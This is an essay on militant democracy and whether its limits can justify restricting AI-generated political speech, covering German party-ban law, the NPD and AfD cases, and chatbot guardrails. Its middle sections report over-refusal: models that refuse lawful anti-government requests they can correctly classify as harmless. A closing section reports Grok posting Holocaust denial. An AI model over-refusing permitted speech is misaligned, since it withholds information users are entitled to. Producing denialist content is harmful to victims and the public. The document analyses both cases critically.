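# Militant democracy and the legitimate limits on AI-generated political speech

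## What militant democracy is, and how political limits reach an AI system

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who actively work to abolish it. Many constitutions written since the Second World War contain some form of it, with Germany's the fullest, and it is the usual European justification for banning parties and punishing certain kinds of political speech. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, such as party members, newspaper editors and speakers at rallies. AI systems now write speeches, answer questions about politics and post messages on their own, and companies and governments already limit the political content these systems produce. Whether the doctrine can justify those limits depends partly on the danger its founder was responding to, and partly on where in an AI system the limits take effect.

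### Loewenstein's argument

The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated after Hitler came to power. He published two articles on the subject in 1937, while teaching at Amherst College. *Democracy constrained or militant* (Croce, 2024) follows the usual account, which traces the European model to those articles.

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, compared the countries where fascist movements had taken hold and found no common cause. Only some had national grievances. Belgium had a tradition of self-government and little acute poverty, yet a new fascist party had just won more than ten per cent of the vote there. He concluded that fascism was a technique for taking power, with hardly any ideas behind it, and that it worked by stirring up emotion through constant repetition, gross simplification,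 and a few visible targets such as Jews, freemasons and bankers.

Fascism was dangerous because it could work largely within democratic law. A fascist movement would organise as an ordinary party, claim the same freedoms of speech, press and assembly as every other party, and use the seats it won to make parliament unworkable. Meanwhile, it would drill a uniformed militia more loyal to the party than to the state. Governments hesitated to deny these rights to one party because doing so seemed to violate their own principles, and Loewenstein compared the machinery of democracy to the Trojan horse. His warning example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended in 1933. Its parliament passed a law for the protection of the Republic in 1922, after the murder of the foreign minister Walther Rathenau, but Bavaria openly defied the law and hostile courts weakened it. A 1932 ban on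 political uniforms lasted less than two months.

Loewenstein thought democracies could fight fascism by legislating against its techniques one at a time, with laws against militias and uniforms and, if necessary, a ban on the party itself. He did not think they could match its emotional appeal, since constitutional government can appeal only to reason. He compared the situation to war, when democracies had always suspended some rights to survive, and he wanted them to act "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

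Loewenstein recognised the objection that ideas outlive the laws against them. Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back, and the Tsar outlawed the communists, who later ruled his empire. Loewenstein granted this but answered that fascism was a technique rather than an idea, and that a state can defeat a technique once it recognises it. If the members of an anti-democratic movement do hold real convictions, his own examples count against a ban.

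### Popper on tolerating the intolerant

Eight years later, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument in a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that unlimited tolerance destroys itself because the intolerant will use it to destroy the tolerant. He concluded that a tolerant society should claim the right to suppress the intolerant, by force if necessary. But he called suppression "most unwise" as long as rational argument and public opinion can keep them in check.

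Writers now cite Popper's note for opposite purposes. The German publicist Ralf Fücks, in *No Freedom for the Enemies of Freedom*, reads Popper as demanding zero tolerance for the intolerant and credits him with originating militant democracy, although Loewenstein's articles came first. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, reads the note as permitting a last resort against people who answer arguments with violence. Mounk's reading fits most of the note and the rest of the book, in which Popper rejected the idea that democracy must copy totalitarian methods to survive. It fits less well with the note's last sentence, where Popper would make incitement to intolerance a crime, as incitement to murder is.

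Loewenstein and Popper differ mainly on timing. Loewenstein wanted the laws in place early, and observed that countries that delayed found it much harder to contain movements that had already taken root. Popper wanted suppression to wait until argument had failed. A limit built into a chatbot applies earlier than either man imagined, before anybody has spoken.

### The tools

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, Loewenstein (1937) sorted the defensive laws of eleven European democracies into fourteen groups, and briefly covered a few others. Those groups include most of the defensive measures states use today.

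A party ban is the most far-reaching measure of militant democracy. Czechoslovakia's act of October 1933 let the government suspend or dissolve any party it considered a danger to the democratic form of the state, with a final appeal to the Supreme Administrative Tribunal. Members of a dissolved party lost their seats and could not hold office, and the state took the party's property. But within two years the German nationalists had regrouped under a new name, carefully obeyed the law, and won forty-four seats in parliament, one fewer than the leading Czech government party. German and European courts have since developed their own tests for when a party ban is justified.

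Association bans extend the same power to groups that are not parties, especially private militias and loose "movements" with no formal membership. In most of the countries Loewenstein surveyed, belonging to such a group was enough to make someone guilty, even if they didn't know its aims.

Loewenstein called speech crimes perhaps the thorniest problem. Some states punished agitation against people for their race, their creed or their loyalty to the republic. Others punished insults to democratic institutions, spreading false rumours, or publicly praising political criminals. Loewenstein approved of these laws but admitted that the line between unlawful slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim". Netanel (2023), in *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms*, counts laws against hate speech, group libel and Holocaust denial among the modern European forms of militant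 democracy. Netanel also includes constructive measures, such as generous funding for independent public broadcasters and tight rules on political advertising.

Exclusion from elections affects candidates directly. Finland, for example, barred subversive parties, which then meant the Communists, from parliament and local councils. Loss of public funds is a later measure, added after states began helping to pay for parties. Since 2017, Germany's constitution has allowed its Federal Constitutional Court to cut off state funding to a party that aims to abolish the democratic order, without banning the party.

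Nearly all of these tools work only against a person or an organisation, and a language model has no seat or party funds to lose. A state can act against the speech itself, the person who publishes it, or the company that runs the system. Which of these makes sense depends on the kind of speech.

### Three kinds of AI-generated political speech

If a campaign worker asks an AI system for a leaflet, edits it and posts it, the worker has used a tool to publish something, much as with a word processor. Lawyers still dispute whether such material deserves the same protection as unaided human speech. The *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) from the Council of Europe, the European human-rights organisation, includes among its criteria whether the expression arose under an individual's agency or automatically, and how far the output reflects what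 the user intended. By both criteria the leaflet is close to the worker's own speech, and a court can hold the worker responsible for it.

A chatbot's private answer differs from published speech. When someone asks a chatbot whether a country would do better without a parliament, nobody publishes the reply. The Council of Europe describes such tailored exchanges as informing an "audience of one". It is doubtful that the chatbot has any right to speak, but the user has a right to receive information and ideas, and a refusal affects that right. Access is already uneven. In a Swiss setting, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that refusals on political questions varied with the language of the question and with added context. Extra context made Google's Gemini refuse less often and xAI's Grok more often.

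Automated mass advocacy is the third kind. An operator sets AI agents to write and post thousands of political messages, or to hold thousands of persuasive conversations, without a person approving each one. This comes closest to what Loewenstein feared, because repetition was a large part of the technique he described. He also thought that fascism needed "the spotlight of the utmost publicity" and could never have grown in the dark, so an AI's private answer to one user fits his diagnosis poorly. Private answers may still matter, because one model answers millions of people, and the Council of Europe warns that effects too small to notice in a single conversation can add up to shifts of opinion across a society.

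### Where a limit can act

A user might ask a chatbot to write a speech praising dictatorship, intending to post it online. The user may be a militant, a novelist, or a teacher preparing a class on the 1930s.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data, the text from which the model learns. A developer could delete every document that praises dictatorship, but someone has to define what counts. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of how much extremist speech such data contain, uses a prompt to check whether a document meets any one of several definitions. One covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to overturn liberal democracy. Another covers political expression that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable. Deleting documents that meet the second definition would remove a good deal of lawful dissent, and a model trained without such texts would probably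 be worse at explaining how dictators won over crowds.

Developers then train the model further towards answers that people prefer, and can teach it to decline requests like this one. These refusals can spread to other requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests by how likely they were to help people organise collective action. Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests even when that potential was low. The researchers then asked the same models, in Chinese, to classify requests instead of answering them. The three models that completed the task recognised low-potential criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. They could draw a distinction that their guardrails did not apply, and the result is over-blocking, the suppression of lawful speech by a rule aimed at something else. Refusal rates alone are not enough to establish whether training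 caused it, since a later step in the system can produce the same refusal.

One such step is to give the chatbot instructions. In most chatbots, the operator places a standing text ahead of every conversation, and a line in it could forbid praise of dictatorship. The operator can change that line in minutes, without retraining the model. An output filter is a separate program that checks the request or the draft answer and blocks what it classes as forbidden. A filter that receives only the draft speech cannot distinguish a novelist's request from a militant's. The Council of Europe accepts that filters have clear benefits, but warns that badly designed ones can amount to censorship.

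Model-level limits are those placed in an AI system's data, training, instructions or filters. They work as prior restraint, stopping speech before it occurs, and they differ in how much evidence they leave for a court to examine.

Other limits apply once the speech exists. If the chatbot writes it and the user posts it, a platform or a court can order its removal. At that point there is a text to review and an author who can object. A label leaves the speech up and tells readers that an AI system produced it. Finally, a state can block the whole service, which stops the speech but also prevents people from using the chatbot for anything else.

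### The three-part test

International law sets a standard for judging such limits when a state imposes them. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, interprets the article in *General comment No. 34* (2011) as requiring that a restriction have a basis in law, serve an aim on a closed list, and be necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar test.

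For example, suppose a state makes it a crime to send voters messages that threaten them with harm if they vote.

The test first requires that the law be accessible to the public, precise enough for people to know what they may not do, and written so that officials do not have unlimited discretion in applying it. A ban on "threatening a voter with harm" passes, but a ban on "endangering democracy" would probably fail because nobody could tell in advance what it covered.

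The permitted aims are the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. They do not include protecting a government from embarrassment. The law against threats protects the right to vote, which falls under the rights of others.

A restriction on speech is necessary only if the state could not protect voters just as well without it. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the language of a community, is unnecessary if the state can protect that community without restricting speech. The Committee accepted that a state needed to move a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community into a non-teaching job to protect children of that faith. The state must also show the precise threat, and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and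 that threat.

The measure must then be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, that no milder measure would work, and that it doesn't restrict speech more than the interest at stake justifies. Prosecuting the person who sent the threats meets all three requirements, but shutting down the messaging service that carried them does not, because a much narrower measure would work. The state also could not extend its law to cover calls to boycott the election. Where voting is voluntary, the Committee treats such calls as political debate, which the law must leave free.

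The speech in praise of dictatorship is a harder case. Under Article 5, the Covenant's own militant clause, nobody can use the Covenant to claim a right to destroy the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee cites that clause but still applies the full test to every restriction, and it rules out banning a site merely for criticizing the government or the political system. It also considers general bans on whole sites and systems incompatible with the Covenant. It wrote this in 2011 about websites, search engines and similar services, a description that fits chatbots well enough. Defenders of militant democracy can accept much of this. Netanel, who wants stronger measures against online propaganda, also asks that limits on speech be proportionate and narrowly aimed at palpable threats.

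The Covenant binds states. If a company chooses not to let its chatbot praise dictators, it has not imposed a restriction by law, though the Committee expects states to protect people against private conduct that impairs their freedom of expression. If a government orders the same refusal, it must justify the order at every step of the test.

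## The case for banning anti-democratic advocacy under court control

Czechoslovakia's act of 1933 let the government dissolve a party first and defend the decision in court afterwards. West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, put the court's ruling first. The federal government and the two legislative chambers can accuse a party of attacking democracy, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban it. The Court has banned two parties since it opened in 1951. In 2017 it refused to ban another, although it found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order. Supporters of militant democracy can point to that record when critics object that governments will always abuse a power to ban their enemies.

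### Why a constitution may protect itself

In the 2017 case, which it won, the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964, argued that "the people are always right" and that removing a whole political tendency therefore violates the people's sovereignty. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) replied that the Basic Law does not guarantee the freedom to abolish the conditions of freedom, an idea the Court had summed up in the 1950s as "No absolute freedom for the enemies of freedom". The Basic Law's drafters had seen how the Weimar party system ended, and they no longer believed that a state could be purely neutral between parties. They chose a few of the many principles that parties hold and decided to defend them against any attack.

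This reply depends on the Court's view of democracy as the rule of the free and equal, in which citizens form the political will and pass it to the state. On this view, a majority has authority because everyone could take part in forming it, so a party that would shut some citizens out is attacking the source of that authority, however many votes it wins. Someone who thinks a majority's authority comes from its size alone will not accept the argument, and evidence about a particular party will not settle that disagreement.

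The NPD also argued, more narrowly, that the ban clause was a relic of the transition from Nazism, and that in any case it covered only violent parties. The Court found nothing in the text that limits the clause to the post-war years. It also held that the clause exists to stop dangers from arising, so the state need not wait for violence. Loewenstein would have agreed on both points. But the Court reasoned that a ban seriously interferes with democracy itself, because citizens form their political will largely through parties. It must therefore read every condition in the clause narrowly, and it may not invent further grounds for a ban.

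### Three powers

Article 21 of the Basic Law covers parties whose aims, or whose adherents' behaviour, show that they seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order or endanger the German state's survival. Only the Bundestag (the elected parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government can apply for a ban, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains. If the Federal Constitutional Court grants the application, it dissolves the party and can also forbid successor organisations and confiscate the party's assets.

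Until the Court has ruled, no official may act against a party's existence, however hostile the party is to the constitution. Article 21 therefore protects parties as well as allowing the Court to ban them. A minister who is convinced that a party is fascist has to collect evidence and persuade judges, and the party can keep campaigning in the meantime.

Article 9 gives associations other than parties much less protection. An interior minister can ban an association directed against the constitutional order, and the association then has to sue to get the ban lifted. Parties get more protection because of the rank the Basic Law gives them. The Court calls them necessary "factors of constitutional life".

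Article 18 applies to individuals. Anyone who abuses freedoms such as expression, the press or assembly to fight the free democratic basic order forfeits them. Here too, only the Federal Constitutional Court can declare the forfeiture and decide how far it goes. The few applications governments made in the last century all failed.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) read these articles together and held that their drafters set the limit of free political debate at "an actively belligerent, aggressive stance" towards the democratic order, not at the mere spreading of anti-constitutional ideas.

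The Court used Article 21 twice in its early years. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party that had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), which had won 2.2 per cent in the previous federal election. In the KPD case, the Court held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. It abandoned that position in the NPD case, and the KPD might well have survived under the present standard.

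### The NPD judgment, step by step

In the late 1960s the NPD had 61 seats in state parliaments and 28,000 members. In the 2013 federal election it won 1.3 per cent of the vote. A first attempt to ban it had failed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants in the party's leadership. The Bundesrat applied again for a ban in December 2013.

The Court examined the state's conduct before it considered the party's politics. It held that the authorities may not keep informants in a party's leadership while ban proceedings are running. They also may not base their application on material that informants played a crucial part in writing, or spy on the party's legal strategy. The Bundesrat had to prove that the authorities had withdrawn their informants, and it did. This requirement matters because a court cannot fairly judge a party by its leaders' words if some of those leaders are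 working for the state.

The judges then defined the free democratic basic order, which Article 21 protects, as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. An attack on any one of them counts as an attack on the order. Dignity includes basic equality before the law, so plans for racist or antisemitic discrimination violate it. Democracy requires that all citizens can take part equally and that state power is accountable to the people. The rule of law requires that officials obey the law, that independent courts check them, and that only the state may use force.

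Much of the constitution lies outside this core. A party may campaign for a monarchy or for abolishing the federal states, because a free democracy can have a king or a single central government. It may even seek to replace parliament with referendums, but it loses protection if it attacks parliament in order to set up a one-party state.

The evidence must come from the party's aims or its adherents' behaviour. The Court looks for the party's real aims, so a moderate programme is no defence if the leaders' speeches, training materials and newspapers show different ones. The Court must then decide whose words and acts to attribute to the party, because every large party includes people who say things its leaders do not want said.

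The Court's rules on attribution are stricter the further a person stands from the leadership:

- What the party's leaders and its own publications say generally counts as the party's position.
- An ordinary member's statement counts if the member made it in a political context and the party approved or condoned it, for example by taking no disciplinary action when it reasonably could have.
- A supporter who is not a member counts only if the party influenced or approved of the behaviour, and applause after the event is usually too little.

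The Bundesrat argued that the NPD should be held responsible for crimes committed in a political climate that the party had helped to create. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a party is responsible for an outsider's crime only if it gave material or organisational help, had personal links with the group that committed it, or had members who took part.

A party cannot be banned for anti-democratic aims alone, even if it professes them openly. It must "seek" to realise them, which the Court took to mean acting systematically in a way that amounts to preparing to abolish the democratic order. The party need not break any criminal law, but isolated outbursts by its members are not enough. The judges stressed that Article 21 allows organisations to be banned but does not punish beliefs.

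The last condition is potentiality, which requires specific and weighty signs that the party's attack could succeed. The state does not have to show that the party already poses a specific danger or will probably win, but there is no need for a preventive ban if success is entirely unlikely. To judge this, the Court looks at the party's membership, organisation, money, election results, allies, seats and methods. Violence is a weighty sign. So is an "atmosphere of fear", even in a single region, if it is likely to keep people from taking part freely in politics.

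The NPD met every condition except this one. It wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and it claimed in one brochure that an African or an Asian could never become German. The Federal Constitutional Court found that this denied the dignity and equality of everyone outside the group, and that the party was working systematically towards its goal. But in more than fifty years the party had never established itself permanently in a state parliament. The Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) lists other signs of weakness: fewer than 6,000 members, one seat in the European Parliament, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments willing to work with it. The NPD's hold on the tiny village of Jamel was a special case. The judges unanimously refused the ban and left the party's acts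 of intimidation to the police and the criminal courts.

The judges also declined to run a separate proportionality test. Where the conditions are met, Article 21 prescribes one consequence, so the Court has no choice of remedies to weigh. The potentiality requirement serves part of the same purpose, because it rules out bans that would protect nothing. It does not allow the Court to choose a milder measure, or to spare a dangerous party because millions of people vote for it. The judges noted that lawmakers could change this by amending the constitution. Parliament did so within months, adding a power to cut off a party's state funding. In January 2024 the Court used that power against the same party, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years.

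### The European Court of Human Rights

A banned party can take its case to the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention has no article on political parties, so the court treats a ban as a restriction on freedom of association. Two Turkish cases show how the court applies this approach.

In *United Communist Party of Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey, whose constitutional court had dissolved a new party over its name and its programme's statements about the Kurds. The party had barely begun its activities, and its programme was almost the only evidence. In *Refah Partisi* (2003), the Strasbourg court upheld the dissolution of the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that had led the governing coalition until 1997. Its leaders had advocated separate legal systems for different religions and had not ruled out using force. The judges held that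 a state need not wait until such a party has seized power and begun to carry out its programme if the danger to democracy is "sufficiently established and imminent".

The Federal Constitutional Court summarises the Strasbourg cases as allowing a party to campaign for any change to the constitution, provided that its means are lawful and democratic and the change itself is compatible with democracy. A ban must also pass the three-part test, in which necessity means a "pressing social need". Strasbourg therefore keeps the proportionality step that the German judges left out, though this step seldom decides a case. The German judges found only two bans, both Turkish, that Strasbourg had held disproportionate whether or not there was a pressing need. Both concerned a few members' support for violence.

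The difference over danger is more serious. In *Refah*, the Strasbourg judges wrote of an imminent danger, while the German test requires only that success be possible. The German judges insisted that their standard is no less strict. They pointed out that Strasbourg had upheld bans on regional parties in Spain for approving of terrorism, without relying on how large or threatening those parties were. Strasbourg also gives states some latitude over timing and takes account of their history, which in Germany includes a party that went from the fringe to absolute power. This reading of the cases is plausible, but the German judges were defending their own standard. Germany has not banned a party since 1956, so the Strasbourg judges have not had to decide whether they agree.

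The Convention also has a militant clause, Article 17, which denies protection to anyone who uses the Convention's rights to destroy the rights of others, much as Article 5 of the UN Covenant does. In 1957 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, relied on Article 17 to dismiss the KPD's complaint without weighing whether the ban had been necessary. The Strasbourg judges were more careful in *United Communist Party*. They first asked whether Turkey had justified the dissolution, and only then considered Article 17, which they found no reason to apply. The order matters because, if Article 17 came first, a government could strip a party of its rights by describing it as an enemy of rights, without ever having to prove the danger.

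### Wunsiedel and the freedom to hold Nazi opinions

Anti-democratic opinions also circulate without any party behind them. The leading German decision on how far the state may restrict them concerns Wunsiedel, a Bavarian town where Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess was buried. A lawyer had registered a yearly commemoration of Hess there, and the local authority banned the one planned for August 2005. It could rely on Section 130(4) of the Criminal Code, which had come into force that April. Under it, anyone who disturbs the public peace by approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates the dignity of its victims faces a fine or up to three years in prison.

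The lawyer objected that the law targeted one political tendency, and asked why it did not also cover the crimes of Communism. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the law was one-sided. Under Article 5 of the Basic Law, the state may normally restrict opinions only through "general laws", which must protect an interest such as public peace against everyone who threatens it, whatever their political position. Section 130(4) is viewpoint-based because it forbids approval of Nazi rule but not of any other tyranny.

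The Court still upheld the law, as an exception. The founders of the Federal Republic built it as the antithesis of the Nazi regime, and the judges held that praise for that regime has effects in Germany that general rules cannot account for. They added that the exception "cannot be transferred to other conflicts". Calling a neutrality rule strict and then suspending it for the opinion one has most reason to hate is awkward, and the judges could justify this only by the country's history. A state without that history cannot use the argument, and Germany itself cannot use it against Islamists or communists.

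The exception is also narrower than it first appears. The Court held that the Basic Law has no general anti-Nazi principle, and that the state may not ban even Nazi ideas because of their intellectual effect on people who hear them. It is not a legitimate aim to protect citizens from disturbing opinions, to prevent a "poisoning of the intellectual atmosphere", or to shield people from an obviously false account of history. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *§ 130.4 of the Criminal Code is compatible with Article 5.1* (2009), it remains lawful to approve of particular measures of the Nazi regime, or to refer positively to dates and places associated with it. The crime is approving of the regime as a rule of violence. Honouring one man can amount to that if he stands for the regime as a whole, which is why the Court upheld the ban on the Hess commemoration.

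For everything else, the judges set out a sliding scale. The state may step in when speech leaves the purely intellectual sphere and endangers people's rights, for example through calls to break the law, intimidation, "aggressive emotionalisation" or the lowering of inhibitions. The more concrete and direct the danger, the easier it is to justify a restriction. The closer a restriction comes to suppressing an opinion as such, the more concrete the danger must be. The last two examples are the loosest terms on the list, so a government that wanted to widen its powers would probably start with them. They also come close to the technique that Loewenstein thought democracies should legislate against.

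### The Compact ban

In 2024, Germany's Interior Ministry tested the limits of association law by banning the publisher of *Compact*, a far-right monthly. The publisher also ran a weekday news programme on YouTube. The ministry treated the company as an association, ordered its dissolution on 5 June and enforced the order in July. On 14 August the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024), Germany's highest administrative court, conditionally suspended the ban. On 24 June 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025) annulled it as unlawful.

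*Germany federal court lifts ban on right-wing Compact magazine* (JURIST) reports that the judges found the magazine's coverage conveyed anti-constitutional ideals and its activities closely matched the ideas of Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist. But *German court rules government ban on far-right Compact magazine not justified* (Skopeliti, 2025) explains that a ban on an association is proportionate only if the anti-constitutional activity is "formative" for the group, and the evidence did not reach that threshold. The official headnotes, which Becker reproduces in a case note, add that if one possible meaning of an ambiguous statement is still within freedom of opinion, officials and judges must adopt that meaning when they examine a ban.

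An association therefore gets a proportionality check that a party does not, and it needs one because a minister can ban it without first going to a judge. Defenders of the system can cite this case in its favour, since the courts did correct the ministry. But the ministerial order kept the magazine's publisher closed for about a month before a court suspended the ban. *Ist das Presse oder kann das weg?* (2025), an article on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, criticises the judgment from the other side. It argues that the judges could probably have upheld the ban if they had built freedom of opinion and of the press more consistently into the law on associations.

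### The dispute over the AfD

The central question about Alternative for Germany (AfD) is also whether extremists within the party define the whole of it. The AfD is far larger than any party the Federal Constitutional Court has considered banning. On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence service raised its classification of the AfD from a suspected case to a confirmed right-wing extremist endeavour. It argued that an ethnic idea of the German people prevails in the party and leads it to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims, in violation of their dignity. The AfD sued three days later.

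The Verwaltungsgericht Köln (2026) announced an interim order on 26 February 2026 in *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*. The order bars Germany's domestic intelligence service from classifying, treating or publicly describing the AfD as confirmed extremist until the court decides the main case. The service can still treat the party as a suspected case. *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* (Knauth, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning. The judges were sufficiently certain that there are efforts within the AfD against the free democratic basic order, but they did not think these shaped the party strongly enough for its overall picture to show an anti-constitutional tendency. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

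This order is provisional and concerns what an intelligence service may say about a party, so it does not decide whether the AfD can be banned. It does suggest that the hardest part of a ban application would be proving a fundamental tendency that belongs to the party itself, which the NPD judgment also requires.

The case against the NPD failed on potentiality, which would be much easier to show against the AfD now. In September 2026 the AfD won 43 per cent of the vote and 39 seats in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, and on 8 December Ulrich Siegmund became the party's first state premier. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) reported that ten of Germany's sixteen states wanted an open-ended review of the prospects for a ban.

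Those who want to ban the AfD rely on a report published in June by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, and described in the International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory*. The organisation collated more than three million data points and concluded that an application for a ban would very probably succeed. It found that the AfD intends to use criminal justice to suppress its opponents, that its rule would violate the dignity of five groups, including Germans with a migrant background, and that it has the means to carry out its aims. More than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars then urged the Bundestag and the government to apply before "it is too late". Past cases support their urgency, since the KPD case took nearly five years and the NPD case more than three, and a party that runs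 a state government can do a good deal in that time.

Opponents see the same 43 per cent as citizens whose choice a ban would cancel. As the International Bar Association puts it, each success of the party makes a ban more pressing for one side and more problematic for the other. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports a poll from late May 2026 in which 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one. If the Court refused to ban the AfD, the party could also present the ruling as proof that it respects the constitution. The Cologne judges' doubts about the party's overall character make that risk hard to dismiss, although they had only an interim case before them.

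Much of this difficulty comes from the potentiality rule. It protects parties too weak to matter, so any party the Court can ban will have a following large enough to make the ban painful. The Court cannot weigh that pain against the danger, because it applies no separate proportionality test. If the AfD met the conditions, the judges would have to dissolve it, whatever its share of the vote. Politicians have to do any weighing earlier, when they decide whether to apply for a ban. The lawyers' letter describes applying as a duty, but politicians have so far treated it as a choice.

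The Social Democrats are pressing for an application to ban the AfD, while Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democrat who now presides over the Bundesrat, wants at least a review, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ein AfD-Ministerpräsident rückt näher*. A review would not oblige anyone to apply. An application needs 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, and states whose governing coalitions disagree usually abstain, which has the same effect as a vote against.

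## The case for applying the same power to AI-generated speech

German party law is designed for opponents that have a name, members, and leaders whose words a court can examine. A campaign in which someone uses AI agents to post anti-democratic messages may have none of these. Supporters of a wider power argue that if a democracy may defend itself against an anti-democratic party, it should be able to do the same against an automated campaign.

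### Why AI might strengthen the argument

Loewenstein thought fascism relied on constant repetition, which used to take a large movement but is now easy with AI systems. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, notes that these systems produce content quickly and easily, and that campaigns can easily adapt it to individual readers. A group with few members and little money might then reach an audience that once required a mass party. If so, German judges would underestimate the danger from the signs they use to measure potentiality. They would not miss it entirely, because they also look at election results and allies, which a large volume of posts doesn't supply.

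The state also cannot deter an AI system, and the person behind it may be anonymous or abroad. The legal scholar Michalina Marcia notes in *Digital Militant Democracy* (2026) that digital interference blurs the line between internal and external threats and makes the source harder to identify. If the state cannot find the person behind the speech, it can act only against the company that runs the model or the platform.

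Liberals usually answer bad speech with more speech. Neil Netanel, whose 2023 article applies militant democracy to social media, replies that the doctrine never accepted this as the only remedy. His reply has more force with AI, because an operator can generate messages faster than people can answer them, and opponents cannot rebut private messages they never see. Opponents could automate their replies, but readers' attention would still be limited. The argument also assumes that these messages change votes, which is an empirical question. Marcia grants that electoral manipulation is much older than AI, and claims only that its present scale, speed and opacity arguably make it a distinct threat.

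### Netanel's principles, and how far they carry over

Netanel accepts that social media threaten democracy more diffusely than the movements that militant democracy was designed to stop. He thinks the doctrine still applies because, in his view, it protects the conditions for public debate, in which equal citizens exchange informed views without coercion or manipulative propaganda.

He argues that a state should keep its limits on speech narrow and proportionate and consider where its own institutions are weak. It should also press platforms to stop spreading material that news media with basic standards of fairness and accuracy would not publish, including hate speech, disinformation and "hyped-up partisan vitriol". Platforms should also give prominence to trustworthy information. His model is the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law that requires large platforms to remove illegal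 content, to assess and reduce the risks that their design poses to elections and civic debate, and to respect their users' fundamental rights.

The duty to assess risks is the easiest to extend to AI. A provider chooses the training data, the instructions and the filters, so it has more control over what its system writes than a platform has over what its users post.

The power to remove speech can apply to AI-generated text only if somebody publishes it. A private answer can be stopped only by refusing to give it, which is a prior restraint. Refusals are also harder for users to challenge than removals. Someone whose post disappears can see that it is gone and complain, but someone refused by a chatbot may never learn which rule caused the refusal.

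The test of what a responsible newspaper would publish works poorly for AI-generated speech. When a platform demotes an angry, one-sided post, the author can still publish it elsewhere. A model that refuses to write anything a newspaper would reject also refuses satirists and furious citizens, whose speech is mostly lawful. Requiring prominence for trustworthy information works just as poorly. A news feed can rank several reliable sources and let the reader choose, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, and a state that decides what must come first in it comes close to mandating content. Requiring chatbots to show their sources would be safer.

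Netanel's requirement of narrow targeting raises a further problem, because providers sell the same model in many countries. They can vary instructions and filters by country, but a limit trained into the model because of one country's weak institutions would apply everywhere.

### An existing crime: Grok and the Holocaust

The smallest extension of this power to AI-generated speech makes no new opinion illegal. Holocaust denial is already a crime in France, and in November 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still visible two days later and had been viewed a million times. The Paris prosecutor's office added it to an existing inquiry.

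The office's cybercrime unit had opened that inquiry in January 2025, after a French lawmaker alleged that X's algorithms were biased. According to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X*, it has since grown to cover sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. Investigators searched X's French premises in February 2026 and summoned Musk and the platform's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. Musk did not appear. In early May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office asked those judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Newsday lists complicity in Grok's denial of crimes against humanity among the alleged offences. Musk denied the initial accusations in July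 2025 and called the inquiry politically motivated.

In late August 2026 Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She did so in a book due out the following week (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). No French court appears to have ruled yet on whether anyone is criminally responsible for what Grok wrote.

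The case weakens the argument about deterrence because, although nobody can punish Grok, X has premises in France and managers whom a prosecutor can summon. The case also does not extend the law to any new opinions. The German law upheld in Wunsiedel is similarly narrow and covers only speech about the Nazi regime.

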